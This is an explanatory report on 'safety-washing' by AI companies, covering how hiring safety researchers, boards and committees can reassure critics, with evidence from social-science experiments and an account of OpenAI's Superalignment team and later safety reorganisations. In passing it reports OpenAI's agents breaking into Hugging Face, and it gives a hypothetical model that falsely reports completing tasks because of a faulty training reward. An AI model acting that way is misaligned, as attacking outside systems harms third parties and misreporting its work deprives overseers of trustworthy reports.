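# Safety-washing by AI companies: how ties to safety researchers and boards can deflect criticism

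## What safety-washing means and which affiliations are involved

Safety-washing is the practice of making an AI company or one of its products look safer, or more committed to safety, than it is. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", the older term for misleading environmental claims. Critics mostly apply the term to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have warned that the technology could be dangerous.

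AI companies keep many ties with people who work on AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. They hire safety researchers, appoint advisers, offer board seats to people with a record of concern about the technology, and let outside organisations test their models. Any public tie of this sort is an affiliation. An affiliation can restrain a company, but it can also reassure people who would otherwise press the company harder, even though the company carries on as before. A single affiliation may have both effects to some degree.

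### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Jay Westerveld, an environmentalist and then a student, coined "greenwashing" in a 1986 essay, according to *What Is Greenwashing?*, a guide from the American environmental group NRDC. He was criticizing hotel notices that ask guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, which also cuts the laundry bill. Such a notice probably does a little good, but it may mislead guests about the hotel as a whole.

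NRDC's definition requires a false or misleading statement. *The Means and End of Greenwash* (Lyon and Montgomery, 2015) defines greenwash by its effect on the audience, as communication that misleads people into overly positive beliefs about an organisation's environmental practices or products. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Final Report on Greenwashing* (2024) uses a broader definition that covers both statements and actions that do not fairly reflect the underlying facts, and it recognises that misleading claims can be spread unintentionally. The inclusion of actions is relevant to safety-washing because appointing someone is an action.

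The term "ethics washing" applied the idea to AI. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), in slides for an event at the European Parliament, defined it as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. This is stricter than the greenwashing definitions because it requires a purpose, and it concerns interference with lawmaking rather than misleading the public. Metzinger was then serving on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where 23 of the 52 members came from companies and, by his count, four were philosophers. Times Higher Education reported that he later told university leaders that technology firms were funding academic research to create an illusion of action. In an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), he said that Huawei, Google and others were making friendly offers to philosophers to recruit them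 for "ethics washing". This criticism concerns whom companies recruit rather than what they say. It is one philosopher's interpretation of their motives, and he did not say what the philosophers who accepted were then able to change.

One participant recalls that people in AI ethics were already using "safety-washing" in conversation by 2018. Adam Scholl proposed "safetywashing" in 2022 to people working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He modelled the term closely on "greenwashing" and defined it as misleadingly portraying oneself or one's project as more helpful to alignment than it is. His example was a start-up that trained models to operate other software and described this as the safest path to general intelligence. Scholl guessed that the project did harm, but said he might be missing something. Lizka Vaintrob's 2023 definition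 covered a company's priorities as well as its products, so it included misleading people into thinking that a company gives safety a high priority. One method she listed was to start or enlarge a safety team and feature it in the press while giving it little power. Both definitions appeared in short, informal posts that raised a suspicion without testing it.

### Washing by claims and washing by affiliation

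In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the word in a narrower, testable sense, to mean presenting gains in a model's general capability as gains in safety. They studied benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. For 26 chat models, they combined results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Where the rankings agree closely, a company can raise its "safety" result just by training a larger model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation was 81.2%. On a test of resistance to human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to talk a model out of its restrictions), it was −31.4%, meaning that more capable models tended to do somewhat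 worse. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely.

Most of the paper concerns such scores, but its discussion lists three sources of the problem. Companies report flattering metrics for public relations, and researchers present capability work as safety work to win grants. Ren and colleagues call the third source "safety by association". Readers treat research as safety work by default when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, even if the same paper under other names would pass for ordinary capability research. They offer this as an observation about their field and did not test it, for instance by changing the names on a paper to see whether readers classified it differently. The idea also applies to companies, since in both cases people rely on a name instead of judging for themselves.

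Safety-washing by claims relies on a metric, a slogan or a published promise. *Safetywashing* is mostly about this, and so is a dispute that broke out in November 2026. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it weakens its safety pledges and races to build the systems it warns about. In a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group where most of Ren's co-authors worked, announced that it had signed the statement ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. The statement is three sentences long and gives no evidence, and some of its signatories run AI companies themselves. Holly Elmore's *Anthropic delenda est*, a campaigner's polemic, calls the company's whole enterprise "safetywashing", arguing that a promise of safe superintelligence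 makes the pursuit of superintelligence respectable. Anthropic has long answered such criticism by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway and that developers who care about safety should be among those leading its development.

All of that concerns what Anthropic says about itself, and one could judge it the same way if the company employed no well-known safety researchers. Washing by affiliation relies instead on a person or a body. The company can do it without making a false claim, by truthfully announcing that a respected researcher has joined or that an outside group has tested the model, and leaving the public to draw the conclusion.

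### A gap between reassurance and influence

An affiliation is safety-washing to the extent that it reassures outsiders more than its influence on the company's decisions justifies. Reassurance here means any easing of outside pressure, as when a journalist drops a line of questioning or a legislator settles for a voluntary promise. Influence means that the company's decisions differ from those management would otherwise have made. The degree of safety-washing varies with the audience. An advisory council may reassure a newspaper reader a good deal but barely reassure a specialist who has read its terms of reference.

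This report measures safety-washing against influence, not directly against how safe the company is, because nobody has an agreed measure of a safe AI system and the people who work on the subject disagree about what "safety" covers. Greenwashing is easier to check because a firm's emissions can be measured, though ESMA found that national supervisors had detected few cases, and had trouble getting good data and establishing breaches where the rules rested on unclear definitions. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from the engineering sense of safety, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property and the environment. It shows how writers on AI have stretched the term outwards, to systemic injustice and human extinction, and downwards, to milder harms such as damage to users' emotional wellbeing. A company whose team works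 on hateful outputs can therefore say in good faith that it works on safety, while a critic who worries about extinction can in equally good faith call that washing. This is one reason why loose accusations can do harm. The company and the critic could still agree on how to find out whether the team has ever changed a decision.

The definition also leaves out motive, which Metzinger's includes. This is a drawback, because deliberate deceit deserves more blame than wishful thinking, and ESMA allows that intent may be an aggravating factor. But outsiders seldom learn a company's motives, and a large company rarely has just one. The research director may want a gifted colleague, the press office may want a good announcement, and the chief executive may want both. If a legislator then becomes less vigilant because of the appointment, the consequences are the same whichever motive prevailed.

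A sincere researcher can provide cover for a company without knowing it. Suppose she joins because she wants to study how models deceive their users, and the company has the largest models. Her reasons are good and so is her work. Outsiders who know her reputation assume that someone careful now oversees releases, although neither she nor the company has said so and she does not attend the meetings where releases are decided. Her sincerity strengthens this reassurance, since hiring a known cynic would not reassure them. She may be slow to notice the effect because she spends her days on real safety work.

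Metzinger's time on the Commission's expert group is a real but milder instance, though the body was public. Including a critic of industry makes a group look more independent, yet by his account industry dominated the guidelines and no non-negotiable red lines remained in them. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalls working with him on passages for the final text, without success. In the op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, and also the best in the world on the subject. Because he said both when the guidelines came out, readers could discount any reassurance they had taken from his membership.

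### What each kind of affiliate can see, decide and say

Affiliations fall into four broad kinds. The table describes the usual arrangement for each, but contracts and company charters vary, and a post may carry more or less authority than its title suggests.

| Affiliate | What they can see | What they can decide | What they can say in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Often a great deal about their own projects, less about the rest | Technical matters within the team; a release only if the company has attached that authority to the post | Little without permission, because of confidentiality terms and the risk of dismissal |
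| Adviser | What management chooses to show | Nothing; an adviser recommends | Whatever the agreement allows; an adviser can also resign |
| Board member | Company information in general, though much of it arrives through management | A vote on whatever comes before the board, which normally includes the choice of chief executive | Little about board business, which directors must usually keep confidential |
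| Outside evaluator | The models, records or staff to which the company grants access | What to conclude from the tests, but not whether the company releases the model | Its findings, within the limits of the agreement |

People with access to a company's internal information often have less freedom to speak about it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped to investigate how the company's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the software company Hugging Face. The three say that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. On either account, the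 three knew a good deal that the public did not and had limited freedom to share it. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were also able to examine internal records of the attack because OpenAI let them.

How much a board member's vote matters depends on the company's structure. Some companies have a nonprofit parent, an organisation without shareholders that controls the business, usually through the right to appoint its directors. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is the OpenAI Foundation. Such a parent must serve its stated mission rather than investors, but it can act only on what its directors learn, and only if they are willing to enforce the mission.

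Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. The directors of such a company must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. This allows them to give up profit for safety but does not require them to in any given case. Under the law of Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, members of the public cannot sue directors for getting the balance wrong.

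A board committee is a smaller group of directors that handles a subject such as pay, audit or safety for the full board. A safety committee may have the authority to stop a release, or it may only write reports. A board observer attends meetings and usually reads the same papers as the directors but cannot vote, and the directors can generally ask an observer to leave during sensitive items. A headline about "a safety expert in the boardroom" could refer to a director, a committee chair or an observer.

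### Three invented cases

An adviser can influence a company without formal power, meaning authority written into a charter, contract or law. For example, she might tell a company that its new model explains too much about growing dangerous viruses, and the company might hold the model back for two months to fix it. Her influence is real if management would not have delayed otherwise. There is little safety-washing as long as the company says it is free to overrule her. The company overstates her influence if it lets people believe that it needs her consent. It can also do so later, if it still cites this episode when a rival is about to launch, delay has become expensive and management no longer returns her calls.

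A safety committee that can veto any release might go five years without doing so, and an outsider couldn't tell from that record whether it had any influence. Engineers may know what the committee would refuse and fix or abandon those models before submitting them, in which case the veto shapes decisions every month even though it is never used. Or the committee may receive a ten-page summary the evening before each launch and approve it. To tell which is happening, an outsider would need to know what information the members received, how early they received it, and whether any plan changed before it reached them.

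Finally, a safety team can do good work on a product it cannot delay. It might build a filter that stops most attempts to use the company's chatbot for fraud. The company ships the filter and users are safer, so the team is not just for show. But when the team reports that the next model has a serious flaw, the company still launches it on the planned date. Whether this is safety-washing depends on what people take the team's existence to guarantee. They can rightly conclude that the filters are better than they would otherwise have been, but they are mistaken if they also conclude that the company will not launch a model until its safety team is satisfied. If the company's publicity encourages that mistaken belief, the team's good work makes it credible.

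## How a respected name reassures outsiders, and whether it softens criticism

Few of the people who judge an AI company can see its internal work. A journalist, a customer or a legislator's aide can read the published test results, policies and press releases. For anything unpublished, they have to trust somebody, and a well-known safety researcher who has just joined the company is an obvious choice.

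### From a name to a smaller demand

Suppose an aide is drafting a bill that would require AI companies to submit new models for outside testing. One company announces that its new head of safety is a professor known for his warnings about AI. The aide cannot examine the company's models, but she has read the professor's work and trusts him. She assumes he examined the company carefully before joining and will object if it does something reckless. The testing requirement now seems less urgent to her, and when the company's lobbyists propose making it voluntary, she agrees.

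The aide's reasoning is understandable, since people choose surgeons and accountants in much the same way. But she has made several inferences, any of which could be wrong.

First, she may have had better evidence available. If an outside evaluator has published findings on the company's latest model, she could learn more from those than from the professor's name, and relying on the announcement mostly saves her the time of reading them.

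The professor earned his safety credential by writing papers on how models deceive people. Those papers give her good reason to believe that he is a capable scientist who took the risks seriously at the time, but not that he can run a department or stand up to a chief executive. He also now has a salary, and perhaps shares, that depend on the company's success. The "halo effect" is psychologists' term for carrying a good impression over from one matter to another.

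The aide's weakest inference is that he has checked the company and can object. Before he joined, he saw what the people recruiting him chose to show him. Since then, the usual limits on employees may have restricted what he can see, decide and say in public. If so, she would hear no objection from him whether or not the company had problems.

Even if the professor had full access and a veto, his appointment would be a poor reason for her to drop the requirement. He can resign, or the company can dismiss him, but a law would still apply after he left. It would also apply to the company's rivals, which never hired him.

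### Colleagues who hold back, and answers that name people

An appointment can also discourage criticism from people who know enough to see its limits. AI safety is a small field, and a researcher who finds fault with a company's latest release may have studied under its head of safety or written papers with him. Criticizing the company publicly would feel like attacking a friend, and she might lose a future job or access to the company's models, so she messages him privately instead. Sometimes that is better, because he may be able to fix the problem that week. But the public never learns of it, and an outsider who sees that no specialist has complained may assume they approve.

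Such restraint leaves no public trace, so it is hard to know how common it is. It clearly has limits, since the Center for AI Safety signed the statement accusing Anthropic of "safety branding" even though it belongs to the same research community as many of the company's staff. Some critics may even be harsher on a company where they have friends, because they expected more of it.

A respected name also helps a company deflect questions. Suppose a reporter asks how many days the safety team had to test a new model, and the company replies that one of the world's most respected researchers leads its safety work. The answer is true and quotable, but it omits the number of days. If the reporter asks again, she seems to be doubting the researcher rather than asking for a figure.

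### How much an appointment should change an observer's mind

An appointment is good evidence of sincerity only if a company that merely wanted cover would be unlikely to make it. Take an observer who gives a 40% chance that a company is sincere, in the sense that it would accept real costs for the sake of safety, and a 60% chance that it is seeking cover. She thinks that 90% of sincere companies would hire a respected researcher to lead their safety work, and that 70% of cover-seeking ones would do the same. Out of 100 companies like this one, 40 are sincere, and 36 of those make the appointment. The other 60 are seeking cover, and 42 of those make it. The chance that a company with such an appointment is sincere is therefore

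36 / (36 + 42) ≈ 46%.

The appointment should raise her estimate by about six points under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Another observer treats the same appointment as strong evidence and goes from 40% to 75%. In effect, she assumes that only 20% of cover-seeking companies would have made it, since 36 / (36 + 12) is 75%. If the true figure is 70%, the appointment has misled her, even though the company has told her nothing untrue.

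By the same numbers, a company that wants to deflect criticism has reason not to leave the post empty. Of the 22 companies that make no such appointment, only 4 are sincere, so the first observer's estimate would drop from 40% to 18%. Making the appointment mainly spares the company that suspicion. Counting appointments doesn't help the observer much either. It would take six, each as informative as the first, to bring her to 75%, and in practice the later ones are weaker evidence, because a company that hires one famous researcher for show will probably hire another.

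A sincere company may still give its head of safety little influence. If half of the sincere companies with such an appointment, and one in ten of the others, let the new head of safety stop a release, then about 22 of the 78 companies (28%) do so. The aide's assumption that the professor could object depends on this lower figure.

These figures are only illustrative, and a defender of the company would dispute the 70%, arguing that a respected researcher has a reputation to lose and would turn down a company that only wanted to borrow it. If researchers refused most such offers, the share of cover-seeking companies that managed to make the appointment might be 20%, and the trusting observer would be right. This is the best reason to treat an appointment as evidence, but its strength depends on what candidates can find out before they accept and on what they ask for. A written veto, for example,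 would be a strong signal because a company seeking only cover would be unwilling to grant one.

### Names and committees in company publicity

AI companies have commercial reasons to want a reputation for safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered what the companies stood to gain from such research. The researchers judged that a reputation for safety probably helps a company attract talented staff and customers. This incentive can lead to real improvements. The largest group of papers, 39% of the total, dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training, and some of these methods also make a chatbot less likely to embarrass its maker by insulting a user. Delaney and colleagues inferred the incentives from the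 companies' situation and did not measure whether a safety reputation had persuaded anyone.

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed how the wording of 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gives each company authority over safety. They found that the companies regularly cited boards, committees and named experts to do this. When OpenAI presented its Safety and Security Committee, for example, it named four directors (including its own chief executive, Sam Altman), five technical and policy experts, and several former security officials whom the committee consulted. Attentive readers would also have learned that the committee's initial job was to make recommendations.

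Another of their examples is Anthropic's announcement that Richard Fontaine, the head of a national-security think tank, had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors, so the post carried some authority. The company quoted a trustee who was convinced that Anthropic "takes these challenges seriously". The trustee cited conversations with Anthropic's leaders and the trust's team, which give outsiders little evidence to rely on.

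De and colleagues also found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across themselves, users and governments, while leaving it unclear who would answer for harm. A list of eminent names fits this pattern, because readers learn who is involved but not who would bear the consequences of a failure. The analysis is interpretive, and De and colleagues set out to be critical. Another reader might see a membership list as ordinary openness, and a company that kept its committee's members secret would deserve more suspicion. The study did not test how readers responded to the texts.

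Sociologists have an explanation for how a company can set up such bodies and carry on as before without anybody lying. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures, such as departments, job titles and procedures, because outsiders expect a proper organisation to have them. Following them all to the letter would get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the structures separate from what their staff do each day, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Staff do the job as they see fit, assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing theirs, and nobody inspects very closely.

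An AI company might create a release committee because legislators, investors and job applicants expect one. Product managers still set launch dates with the sales team, and engineers come to see the committee's questions as paperwork. The committee's members may believe that they are overseeing releases. But this decoupling of the committee from actual release decisions need not last. A member the company appointed mainly for appearances may take the role seriously, demand the test data and find allies among the engineers.

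### Experiments on structures, awards and voluntary promises

Psychologists have used diversity programmes to test how people react to a company whose formal structures look good but whose treatment of staff does not. In *Presumed Fair*, Kaiser, Major and colleagues found that the mere presence of such a programme made white people and men see a company as fairer to minorities and women, even when the company had clearly disadvantaged those groups. In *It's fair for us*, Brady, Kaiser and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether women would make the same mistake about sexism. In the first, the company's hiring decisions disadvantaged women, but participants rated its procedures as fairer to women if it offered diversity training, and they gave less support to a lawsuit over sexism.

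The third experiment in *It's Fair for Us* tested something closer to an outside endorsement. Women saw a company as fairer and less discriminatory when it had been recognized for its gender diversity practices. The effect was strongest among women who held "benevolent sexist" beliefs, roughly the view that women need men's protection.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Workplace Diversity Initiatives May Mask Discrimination* describes another experiment in which an audience's prior trust made a difference. The 135 white and Latino participants read about a company that either had or had not won diversity awards, then read a Latino employee's complaint of discrimination. White participants generally thought the company was fairer if it had won awards, and thought worse of the employee who complained. Latino participants who were confident that society is just responded the same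 way, while those who lacked this confidence were mostly unaffected by the awards.

If people react to safety structures in the same way, a famous safety team could make an employee's warning about a dangerous release harder to believe. This would mainly affect people who already trust the company or the industry, and might barely influence experienced critics. However, the participants had only a short description, and a reporter who has followed a company for years knows much more.

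These experiments concern how fair individual companies seem. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary action weakens the demand for laws, which is nearer to the aide's case. In their experiments, voters, environmental activists and government officials stated how strongly they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then read about a voluntary programme and answered again. The programmes varied in depth (packaging with 30% or 70% recycled content) and in breadth (half of the companies in the industry or all of them). Relatively modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company took part.

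Malhotra (2019) gave some figures from simulations in a summary for general readers:

| Voluntary action by companies | Cases in which supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Whole industry, shallow | 16% |
| Whole industry, deep | 4% |

Wanting less regulation is reasonable once companies have dealt with part of the problem themselves, but the shallow programme had about four-fifths of the political effect of the deep one. Malhotra concluded that greenwashing by a whole industry may work. By this reasoning, one company's safety appointment probably does little, since it resembles a narrow programme. The effect could be larger if every leading developer has a safety team and an advisory group, and legislators come to feel that the industry is dealing with the problem.

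Voluntary action can also have the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies of how announced changes in corporate practice affect support for laws requiring the same practice. The studies found that such announcements can increase support by drawing attention to a problem that needs regulation, though this depended on people's political orientation. A prominent safety hire could have a similar effect, because some people will take it as a sign that the company's product is worrying.

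### Share prices, fines and the limits of the comparison

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, tested whether socially responsible activity protects a company's market value against bad news. They found an "insurance-like" benefit from activities aimed at society at large, but not from those aimed at the company's trading partners. The usual explanation is that good works build up goodwill, which makes people punish a later offence less severely. Published safety research would seem to offer the same protection, since its declared beneficiary is society. But share prices reflect what investors expect, so they may hold up either because investors think critics will be lenient or because they think a responsible company is less likely to offend again.

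A study of bribery penalties gives more direct evidence of how officials behave. *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) examined 131 cases, settled between 1989 and 2016, in which American companies had bribed foreign officials. In almost all of them, the company and the prosecutors bargained over the penalty. The study compared each penalty, as a proportion of the revenue from the bribes, with a commercial rating of the company's social responsibility. A rating one point higher was associated with a penalty about 30%, or $6.6 million, lower.

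The better-rated companies might have paid less outrageous bribes. To account for this possibility, Hong and colleagues used the volume of law in a company's home state, adjusted for population. Companies in states with more law tend to have higher ratings, but those laws do not govern a foreign subsidiary's conduct abroad. When the researchers used only the part of the rating that this measure predicts, the reduction grew to 65%, or $14.3 million.

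The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. Companies based in heavily legislated states may differ in other ways, such as employing better lawyers, and the revenue from the bribes had to be estimated in 48 of the 131 cases. The size of the effect has also changed a great deal between versions of the work. *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015) put the difference at $2 million in fines. It found no link between the ratings and either the character of the bribes or the companies' cooperation, which points towards a halo effect. But the prosecutors may not have been misled themselves. Hong and colleagues suggest that they may have settled for less because they expected a jury to favour a company with a good name.

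None of this evidence concerns safety appointments. A company could gain a point on the rating by regularly giving more than 1.5% of its pre-tax earnings to charity, which is a much larger commitment than hiring one researcher. Relying on a researcher's reputation is also riskier than citing an award or a rating, because the researcher can resign and explain why. On the other hand, people judging whether an unreleased AI model is dangerous usually have much less evidence than prosecutors in a bribery case, so they may rely more on a respected name. Still, officials do not always settle for reassurance, and two state attorneys general obtained formal agreements from OpenAI in 2025.

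None of these studies measured how a safety appointment affects an AI company's critics or regulators. Malhotra and colleagues' method would suit this question. Researchers could ask legislative staff how strongly they support mandatory testing, tell them that a respected scientist has joined a company, and ask again. One group would read that the scientist can stop a release, another that the scientist can only advise, and a third would read nothing about the scientist's powers. If support fell equally in all three groups, the drop would be due to the scientist's name, regardless of the scientist's actual authority.

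## Hiring safety researchers and announcing safety teams

A safety team often gets the most public attention on the day a company announces it. The company names the team's leaders, describes the danger they will work on and sometimes promises a budget, and newspapers report it. The team's later influence depends on details that companies rarely publish, such as how many chips it can use, whether the company replaces people who leave, and whether its head attends the meetings where executives set launch dates. A company can intend to support the team and then withdraw that support a year later, when a rival releases a better model and every department wants the same chips. Outsiders who found the announcement reassuring have little reason to check whether the support continued.

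### The Superalignment team and its 20%

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and closed it ten months later. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company wrote that AI systems much smarter than people might arrive within the decade and could cause human extinction, and that it had no way of controlling them. It aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, would lead the work with Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

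The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale. Researchers would use AI assistants to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. They would search the resulting model for bad behaviour and examine its internal workings. As a final test, they would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods caught them. This work required a great deal of compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, so the promised budget mattered as much as which researchers were on the team.

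In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* later described this as 20% of the company's total compute, which is probably how most people remembered it, but OpenAI had promised less. The 20% applied only to compute it had already secured, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more chips. OpenAI committed it to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected several teams to contribute, so it was not necessarily all for the Superalignment team. OpenAI also didn't say how the compute would be spread over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quoted a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

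If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the pledge would come to 20 units by July 2027. Spread evenly, that is 5 units a year, so the team should have received about 4 by the time it closed. If most of the compute was due in the last year, OpenAI could have given the team less than 1 unit and still claimed to be on schedule. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units by 2027, the whole pledge would amount to 2% of its compute. Close readers of the announcement could have noticed that it gave no timetable, but nobody outside the company could have checked how much compute the team received.

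Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. They said that its computing power came through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions. The team still did some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

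Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five said that it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. One source said that the shortage had existed from the beginning. The first account suggests that a real commitment weakened when Sutskever lost influence, while the second suggests that the pledge never had much effect on the budget.

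All six were anonymous, mostly because they feared for their jobs or their shares. People on a team that is short of chips also may not know how often other teams' requests are refused. But Leike made part of the complaint under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's departure, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time and had reached a breaking point.

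OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. Many researchers would defend that approach, since models that don't exist yet can't be tested. It was still a large change from the project OpenAI had called critical ten months earlier, and the company did not publish how much compute that project had used.

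None of this proves that the original announcement was insincere. OpenAI committed its chief scientist to the work, which a company seeking only cover would be unwilling to do, so outsiders were right to treat the commitment as evidence of OpenAI's intentions in July 2023. By the spring of 2024 it was weak evidence, because Sutskever was no longer working at the company and the team was losing arguments over chips. Anyone who still took the 20% as a sign of what safety researchers could obtain at OpenAI was more reassured than the facts justified.

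### Later closures and reorganisations at OpenAI

Safety researchers continued to leave OpenAI. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and about 16 remained. AGI is a system roughly as capable as a person in every area. He described people "individually giving up", not an organised protest. The figures are one former employee's estimate, made after he had left, but they suggest that closing one team was only part of the change.

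In October 2024 Miles Brundage left OpenAI, and the company split up the AGI Readiness team he led, which had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the wider world were for AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the team's work went to the company's new chief economist, while Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. The next team to close was Mission Alignment, meant to keep OpenAI's work true to its stated mission of benefiting humanity. Summarising a report by the newsletter Platformer, Çıtak (2026) wrote in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026, after 16 months, and moved its members to other divisions. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He had left the company by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

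The changes of July 2026 affected a larger and more practical part of OpenAI. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, oversaw work such as training models to follow safety rules and testing them for dangerous abilities. He left as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a head of research.

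A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also broken up its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relayed the report. The break-up supposedly took place at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

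The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. In both, senior staff handle separate subjects, but OpenAI regards those people as a team and the newspaper did not. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture. She later added OpenAI's reply to the article and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment first. The reply weakens her objection because it names one person who receives all the results. It leaves open whether Jain's staff combine them into a single judgement before a launch, and whether Jain can stop the launch if the results look bad. The arrangement was also not entirely new, since an OpenAI spokesperson had already said in 2025 that preparedness work was spread across several teams.

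OpenAI announced Superalignment on its own website, but the public learned of most of these later changes from journalists with sources inside the company. This fits the idea that a team's creation gets more publicity than its decline. But the press covered this decline widely, and an outsider who read technology news in 2026 would have had little reason to think OpenAI's safety organisation was stable.

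Turnover is also weak evidence that a company is neglecting safety in particular. OpenAI lost its product chief, the head of its video project Sora and a chief technology officer on one day in April 2026. Its chief revenue officer announced her departure that August, after less than a year, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Showing that safety teams fare worse than others would require comparing how long each kind of team lasts and what happens to its budget, and those figures are not public.

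### The case for integration

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the July merger in a memo to staff. He wrote that safety work should be part of developing the most advanced models and have an earlier, more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

There is a good argument for having safety researchers work with the training group. Suppose a separate safety team receives a finished model three weeks before launch and finds that it falsely reports completing tasks. The cause may be how the company rewarded it during training, months earlier. At this stage the team can ask for a delay, add a filter or write a warning. A safety researcher working with the training group might have noticed the faulty reward in the first week and changed it easily. Separation can also cause friction. After Superalignment closed, several safety experts told The Information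 that isolating it from the rest of OpenAI's research may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude. Kahn's account of refused requests is consistent with that, since Superalignment had to ask the managers of the main research effort for chips.

Critics reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay a product. A vice president responsible for both research and safety has to weigh one against the other, and may settle a disagreement before anyone above her knows about it. The safety researcher in the example can easily fix the faulty reward if the fix has little downside, but if it would make the model noticeably worse at programming, she has to persuade a manager whose success depends on how well the model programs.

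But a company can place most of its safety researchers in the research groups and still keep a few people outside them who examine the finished model and can reject it. Chen's argument is a good reason to involve safety staff early, but not to remove a separate check at the end. OpenAI can point to the Safety and Security Committee as such a check, since it is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and is outside the research organisation.

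Spreading safety work across a company also makes the company harder to judge from outside. A separate team has a leader who may resign publicly and a budget that may leak. When safety is part of everyone's job, a reporter cannot easily tell whether that work has grown or shrunk.

### Counting the staff

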